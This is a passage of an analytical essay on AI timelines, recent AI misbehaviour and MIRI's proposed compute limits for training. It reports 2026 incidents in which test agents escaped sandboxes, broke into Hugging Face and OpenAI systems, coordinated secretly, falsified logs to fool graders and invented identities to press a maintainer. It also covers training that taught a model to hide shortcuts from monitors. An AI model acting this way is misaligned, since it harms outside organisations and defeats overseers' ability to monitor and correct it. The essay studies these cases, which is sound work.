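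Even if the trend continued exactly, a 270-hour horizon, or about seven working weeks, would not amount to superintelligence. METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so a skilled person can finish a seven-week task. A model that fails half the time is also unreliable for work in which one mistake ruins the rest. Someone would still have to decide which program is worth seven weeks of work, which is a different skill from writing it to a clear specification.

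Long time horizons could still bring AI close to replacing human researchers, but forecasters don't know how long they would need to be. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, tried to work out when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what time horizon this would take, or whether any finite one would be enough. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut one estimate of the required horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. That is a large revision to base on an impression of one model, and it brought the forecast date closer without any change in the measured trend.

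### AI that speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research long before it can replace researchers. Companies usually keep evidence of this private, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusual. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models.

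METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had climbed the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

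Readers cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the redactions to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions don't suggest that Anthropic dictated them. Still, anyone who accepts the factor of two has to rely partly on METR's judgement.

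Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the report was less definite, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning line.

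On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed current models do. After reading METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

This episode supports MIRI's claim that people may not recognise a dangerous point when they reach it. Anthropic had defined its threshold in advance and had all the relevant data, yet it could not say clearly whether it had crossed it. But outsiders detected the acceleration and published a warning while people were still doing the research. MIRI's first ability, research without people, would be a much larger step than doubling the speed of a company staffed by people. People at Anthropic still decide which experiments are worth running,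 and METR's tests suggest that models are only beginning to be useful for such decisions. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

### Models that might be dangerous to run

The strongest recent evidence about the second ability concerns hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports giving two OpenAI models a simulated company network to attack. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. The median cost for the newer model was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended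 network until April.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might notice the intrusion and disconnect its machines. The result therefore shows that a model can break into a well-protected network if nobody responds to the attack. It falls far short of showing that a model could bring down a country's power supply, let alone kill everyone.

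The result does make a stolen model more alarming. OpenAI's customers use GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, but someone who stole the weights could try to remove them, and could then run many attacks at once for a few hundred dollars each. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability, so MIRI isn't alone in its concern. To cause extinction, a model would have to do much more than hack. It would have to survive people's attempts to stop it and have a way to kill people who don't depend on a particular network.

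### When forecasters expect superintelligence

Recent forecasts range from months to decades, partly because they concern different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the dates when AI takes over AI research, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research next year and still think that human extinction will never happen.

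Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives one of the shortest forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano does not say a takeover is the most likely outcome. Mowshowitz thinks people are unlikely to lose control during 2027, and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%.

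The AI Futures Project is more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the update was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI alone has sped progress up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Simple extrapolations then put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The group's fuller model, fitted to METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

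The group's record gives no strong reason to trust these dates to within a few months. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, and the group could not settle why the model had been wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. The forecast also depends on a METR estimate that could be as low as 1.3, which would remove much of the reason for the earlier dates.

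Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, moved in the same direction for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI improved so quickly at mathematics. This change of mind is reasonable if ability in mathematics carries over to work that has no proof checker. METR's tests of judgement suggest that so far it carries over only partly.

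Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who called MIRI's theory unfalsifiable, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel published in late November, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He has argued in earlier work that research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people to think of them. If he is right, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and progress would speed up by much less than in proportion to their number.

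In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Factories had to be redesigned before electric motors made them much more productive, and hospitals cannot replace their procedures each time a model improves. Such delays are a good reason to doubt that all white-collar work will disappear by 2028. They are a weaker reason to doubt that AI is close to the first ability MIRI fears, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. Naam's figures are better evidence that change will be slow, since they come from inside AI companies and still show models struggling with ordinary work.

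Erdil, who made one of the slower forecasts, also gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so rapidly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. If that estimate is right, governments that plan around the 2040 date have about a 20% chance of being more than a decade too late.

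## What recent AI misbehaviour shows about control

MIRI's premise that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals assumes that developers can't make an AI do what they intend. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but in 2026, AI agents in hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute went beyond the tests and acted against real companies and people.

### The attack on Hugging Face

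On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unusually persistent research model, which OpenAI had no plans to release, did most of what followed. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. It had left off many of the safeguards used on its customers' models to see what the models could do without them.

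The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they then searched other companies' computers for help with their tasks. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for several of its systems. From 13 July they turned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

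Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that, only a day before this disclosure, the company had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August.

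OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, though the people in charge of the repair did not know the board existed. OpenAI then restarted the tests.

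### What METR's investigation added

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until then, the attack had seemed to be the work of one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

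The agents' reasons were odd. Within four hours, as Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains, they had a cheat that produced the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's grader did not check this. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and the most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the grader worked. All that hacking did nothing for their scores. (To say that an agent "concluded" or "believed" something means here that it wrote as much in its reasoning, the running notes a model produces as it works.)

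The agents were also quite well organised. One handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ended their own runs, giving up their chance of a good score, to find out something useful to the rest. The agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found examples in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all of these examples were small trials. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. They expected an automated grader to read the record.

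Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that read about the hacking on the board and called it "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because its task did not cover attacks on Hugging Face, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's training had evidently given the models some sense of what was off limits, but many acted against it after a little encouragement from other agents.

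METR's findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", do much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says every important removal is noted in the text. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and its investigation stopped at 13 July, so it did not cover the days when the agents were breaking into OpenAI.

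### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Their behaviour was more excusable than that of OpenAI's models, because Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A setup mistake had left them connected, and they mistook real computers for part of the exercise.

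The models reacted differently as evidence mounted that the computers were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that what it was planning would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That is a reasonable description of the runs in which the models were mistaken, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the computers were real.

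A more worrying case came the same month from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by honest means. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. It found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

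### When training hides the cheating

Training models not to do such things can go wrong, as an accident Google described in October 2026 shows. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting credit for a task without really doing it, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

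In a training run that penalised the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but took more of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

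Training strengthens whatever scores well. A shortcut that the model announced in its reasoning could lose the model points, while the same shortcut taken silently still earned them, so training made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts. This could happen without the model planning to hide anything. The run was small, Google did not use it for any product, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. The result also does not show that punishing bad behaviour always backfires, since a penalty based on a reliable check of the finished work might have reduced the cheating itself. But developers can only penalise what they detect, so a model can avoid penalties either by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch.

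This matters because AI companies depend heavily on reading their models' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitors, which do this automatically, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on those tests. OpenAI's claim may slightly overstate how well they work, since it improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. If training teaches models not to mention their misbehaviour, such monitors will miss more of it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that frontier models are already becoming harder to oversee.

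### Two ways to read the record

MIRI sees recent AI misbehaviour as an early form of the failure it predicted. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe AI agents "breaking loose" inside OpenAI, acquiring resources, choosing leaders and sacrificing themselves for the group. They repeat Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a series of secret "civilizations", each wiped out and then restarted.

OpenAI's own analysis gives this reading some support. The company found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes the messages began when models trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. OpenAI wanted none of this behaviour, which illustrates MIRI's point that developers reward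 behaviour without choosing the goals that come with it. MIRI also expects capable systems to work around obstacles, and these agents kept doing so for days.

Cheating by itself is weaker support for MIRI's case, because researchers who don't share its conclusions also expected it. About a decade ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. MIRI's theory also explains less about why some agents refused, or why their surroundings made so much difference. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

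Others see a failure of ordinary precautions. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued a benchmark far too aggressively. This explains why the trouble centred on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks, some of them impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had little reason to give up, and nobody was watching. Engineers can fix all of these problems, and OpenAI has begun to. It paused some training, now requires monitoring for tests of its strongest models, and is rewarding models that report a broken task instead of trying to get around it.

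The damage was also limited. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. There is also some evidence of improvement. The one Anthropic model that stopped was the newest of the three, though Anthropic warns against reading much into so few cases. In November OpenAI announced that its GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, although in two tests they more often failed to mention problems that had blocked them. One can accept all this and still be alarmed about later models. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rates the risk from current models as low, but he also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" in a comment quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more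 seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026).

However, people caught these incidents late. OpenAI's alert came a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face, and by then the agents had also got into OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, and the company found it in July only because it went looking. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Even a hundredfold reduction in bad behaviour would leave some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because one agent's message was enough to start the main board.

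### Telling cheating from power-seeking

The two readings overlap more than they seem to. In MIRI's argument, an AI takes control of things because control helps it achieve some other goal, and the agents that collected Hugging Face's credentials to get past a grader did that on a small scale. The two readings still disagree about whether such behaviour ends with the task. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no further use for stolen credentials once it has passed, whereas an agent with a longer-lasting goal would keep them.

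Researchers could test this by giving agents the correct flag, convincing them that it was enough to pass, and leaving further access open to them. If the agents submitted the flag and stopped, that would point to cheating. If they kept gathering credentials, tried to keep themselves running after the task was over, or left behind access that later agents could use for unrelated purposes, that would support MIRI's case. Researchers would also need to try this with agents that did not appear to suspect a test, because a power-seeking agent that knew people were watching might stop too.

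The evidence is mixed. Most of the reasoning that METR read was about the grader, which suggests cheating. Anthropic found that none of its models tried to copy itself out of the test, and AISI's agents did not attack the institute's own systems. But OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That could be a roundabout way of passing the test, or the start of behaviour with less limited aims.

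The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants outsiders to examine what caused the most serious ones. An obvious place to start would be the agents' reasoning from 13 to 19 July, when they had finished with Hugging Face and were working their way into OpenAI. If they were still trying to get past the grader, the simpler explanation would probably be enough.

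## The limits on computing power used for training

MIRI's draft agreement would use four numbers to limit how much computation developers can put into training new models. It does not depend on knowing why those agents behaved as they did.

| Limit | What it covers | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | Any training run | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
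| 10^23 FLOP (Strict Post-training Threshold) | Further training of a model that already exists | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | Any training run | Ban |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any connected set of AI chips | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to give the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. During the run, the CTB could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour looked worrying. People could train any model using less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it.

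The 10^23 FLOP limit is meant for models built before the agreement, because any further training of such a model counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models. Governments can't stop people from using the published models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from making large modifications to them.

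The draft also sets a rule for counting FLOP, because chips can use numbers of different precision. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Developers would count the operations they performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers would not halve the total.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or they work together on one job. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building, even in different rooms.

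### Why the limits are so low

MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late. They can calculate the FLOP before they start. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why nobody can work out a safe number of FLOP in advance. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but they don't know at what error rate a model becomes able to do AI research. The predictions also fail when algorithms or data improve. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

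Two other considerations favor lower limits. By late 2025, AI companies were already saying they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three a year, and MIRI later estimated that the factor might be 60.

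The fog comparison is a good reason to brake, but it doesn't justify setting the limit at 10^24 FLOP rather than 10^23 or 10^25. The best support for 10^24 is that by 2025 people had for some time used models trained with about that much computing power without a catastrophe, so another one built with the same methods would probably be safe too. That reasoning gets weaker as methods improve. MIRI calls its choice "a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence, even with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins.

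### How the limits compare with real models

The Strict Threshold is a little below the computing power used to train several well-known models of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24. OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 and would have been legal under the treaty with approval.

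The frontier models of 2026 exceed the limit by much more. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, which is 500 times the limit. Anthropic's models seem to have used less. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the company's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, adds that this figure includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. A fair estimate for the frontier is therefore between 100 and 500 times the Strict Threshold.

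### What sixteen chips can do

Some arithmetic helps explain the limit on clusters. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so sixteen running at half their rated speed can do about 8 × 10^15. At that rate, reaching 10^22 FLOP takes roughly two weeks, and reaching 10^24 takes about four years. With 8-bit numbers, which Scher and colleagues assume, the times fall to 7.3 days and two years.

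The owner of the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities could easily evade the approval rule, but would need years to break the ban on large runs. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take two centuries. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in three months would take about 130 H100s, even with 8-bit numbers, and that many chips would have to be in a declared facility. Enforcing the Strict Threshold therefore depends mostly on the cluster rule, which works only if governments can find clusters slightly larger than 16 chips, and MIRI says they probably can't do so reliably.

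The rule protects the post-training limit much less well. At the same 8-bit rate, sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so an owner could train a published model past the limit without ever having enough chips to attract an inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest that the CTB might have to lower the cluster limit to eight H100s, but that would only extend the time to about five months. This much training would not turn an ordinary model into a superintelligence, but it could make a model better at some dangerous speciality, which is one of the things the limit is supposed to prevent.

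### Why other proposals allow much more

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips. Four of them include numbers: MIRI's; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring for training above | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for speeds above | Ban on speeds above |
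|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP a second (about 100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP a second (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP a second (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP a second (about 100,000 H100s) |

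The strictest ban starts at a thousandth of the computation that the loosest ones allow. Much of this difference depends on whether a limit would stop the next generation of models or roll back part of the current one. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is twice the computation used in the largest known training run, so companies could keep building models like today's, under licence. MIRI's limit would keep every new general-purpose model well below the best existing ones.

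A high limit is also much easier to enforce. Breaking a 10^27 limit within three months would take about 130,000 H100s, a thousand times as many as breaking MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that governments could find most facilities with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them, and that smaller ones would be much harder to find. MIRI gave ease of monitoring little weight, on the grounds that an enforceable limit is no use if it allows what governments are trying to prevent. That is true, but a limit they can't enforce may restrain only honest developers.

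Anthropic's figures weaken the case for the higher limits. backslashN thought they looked like "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computation, because small, unmonitored projects may be closer to the frontier than people thought. Nesov answered that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. The news is less bad for MIRI's draft, since 10^26 FLOP is still a hundred times its limit. But a limit of 10^27 would have allowed most of the Claude models that caused alarm in 2026, with a licence, which is a reason to prefer a lower limit for anyone who thinks those models are close to dangerous.

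Existing laws are looser still, because they don't ban training at any scale. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. Developers of models above these thresholds have extra duties, such as publishing safety information.

### Whether FLOP measures danger

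People objected to limits of this kind before MIRI wrote its draft. The AI company Cohere argued in a 2024 policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, that more computation does not always make a model more capable, and that a more capable model is not always more dangerous. A model trained on good data with good algorithms can outperform a larger one, and a model that designs toxins may be more dangerous than a much bigger one that writes advertisements. MIRI accepts that the number of operations used in training (FLOP) tracks capability only roughly. It replies that the agreement would make the link tighter by also restricting research on better algorithms, and that inspectors can check the number of operations from outside by monitoring chips.

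In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. Loss has an advantage over FLOP because it improves when a developer finds a better method as well as when the developer uses more chips. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Counting operations alone could miss much of an improvement like that.

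Loss also has problems as a measure. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Companies also divide text into pieces of different sizes before training. Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character. A worse problem for a treaty between rivals is that inspectors would need the model itself, because nobody can work out its loss by watching the chips that train it.

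Loss would therefore be a useful addition to the draft, but a poor replacement for FLOP. The CTB could measure loss on the partly trained models that developers hand over during approved runs, and stop a run if its loss was falling suspiciously fast.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

A developer who can't train a larger model can use more computation each time a smaller one answers a question. In late 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a kind that writes out many intermediate steps before answering. On some science and mathematics tests, such models matched ordinary ones trained with ten times as much computation. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift towards inference, the running of trained models, could "derail" regulation based on training. *The Inference Gap* similarly argues that a developer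 might escape the AI Act and companies' own safety policies by combining a training run below the threshold with a great deal of inference.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's warning during a fellowship at MIRI, using published results from four benchmarks. The extra thinking helped less and less, and after a certain point scores stopped rising. Models with more training also did better at every level of inference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed some 111,000 tokens (pieces of text) to score 70%. Those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25, but the token counts give 14.)

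If that trade-off between training and inference held across the whole range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 200 times as much inference as one trained with 10^26 to get the same score. Its score would probably stop rising long before that. The two gpt-oss models suggest that this limit matters most for difficult work. The larger one used nine times as much training computation, and its score on a test of scientific programming rose about five times as fast with each extra token. On an easier test, the smaller model gained more.

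This is fairly good news for the training limits, but the data are limited. Ruiloba Portilla had few results for each level of training, mostly from questions with checkable answers, and had to rely on outside estimates of how much computation many of the models had used. Models have also become able to make good use of more thinking over time. The study covers single attempts at a test, not the best of thousands of attempts. OpenAI's agents proved their Navier–Stokes result with a huge amount of inference on one problem, and these benchmarks don't show at what point adding more inference in that way stops improving results.

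Ord's other warning, which is harder to answer, is that a developer could have a model think at length about many problems, keep the best solutions, and train a new model of the same size to produce them quickly. The new model could then repeat the process from a higher starting level. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in much this way. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether companies are doing this, but found that the conditions for it exist. The cost of running one large set of tests at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000.

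The draft agreement defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's weights, which includes reinforcement learning and self-play. The definition does not clearly include the inference used to write a library of solutions before training. A developer might therefore use 10^25 FLOP to produce excellent training data, then train on it in a legal run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would see the data before approving the run and could refuse, but they would need a rule for when to do so. Negotiators could supply one by counting the computation used to produce machine-written data towards the limit.

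### Harmless work below the limits

MIRI set the Monitored Threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but it is still low for professionals. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars, so a 10^22 run should cost about $10,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A team that wanted to train a model of that size on medical scans would need written permission from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese.

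The draft allows exceptions. The CTB could presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, or let them exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. This should accommodate most specialised models, if the CTB grants exceptions quickly. Other harmless work would come under inspection because of the hardware it uses. Scher and colleagues count every supercomputer as a covered cluster, so inspectors would check a weather service's machine even if it never trained an AI. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs wording that clearly excludes things like spellcheckers.

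Exceptions can't prevent the largest loss, that of better general-purpose models. The Strict Threshold is meant to stop the development of an assistant that is good at medicine, law and programming, even if its makers have good intentions. MIRI accepts that limits set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and would raise them if it knew where the danger began.

### Models that already exist

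If dangerous models have already been built, governments must control inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues say the same is true if a model could do a substantial part of AI development. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that using existing models could bring superintelligence much closer.

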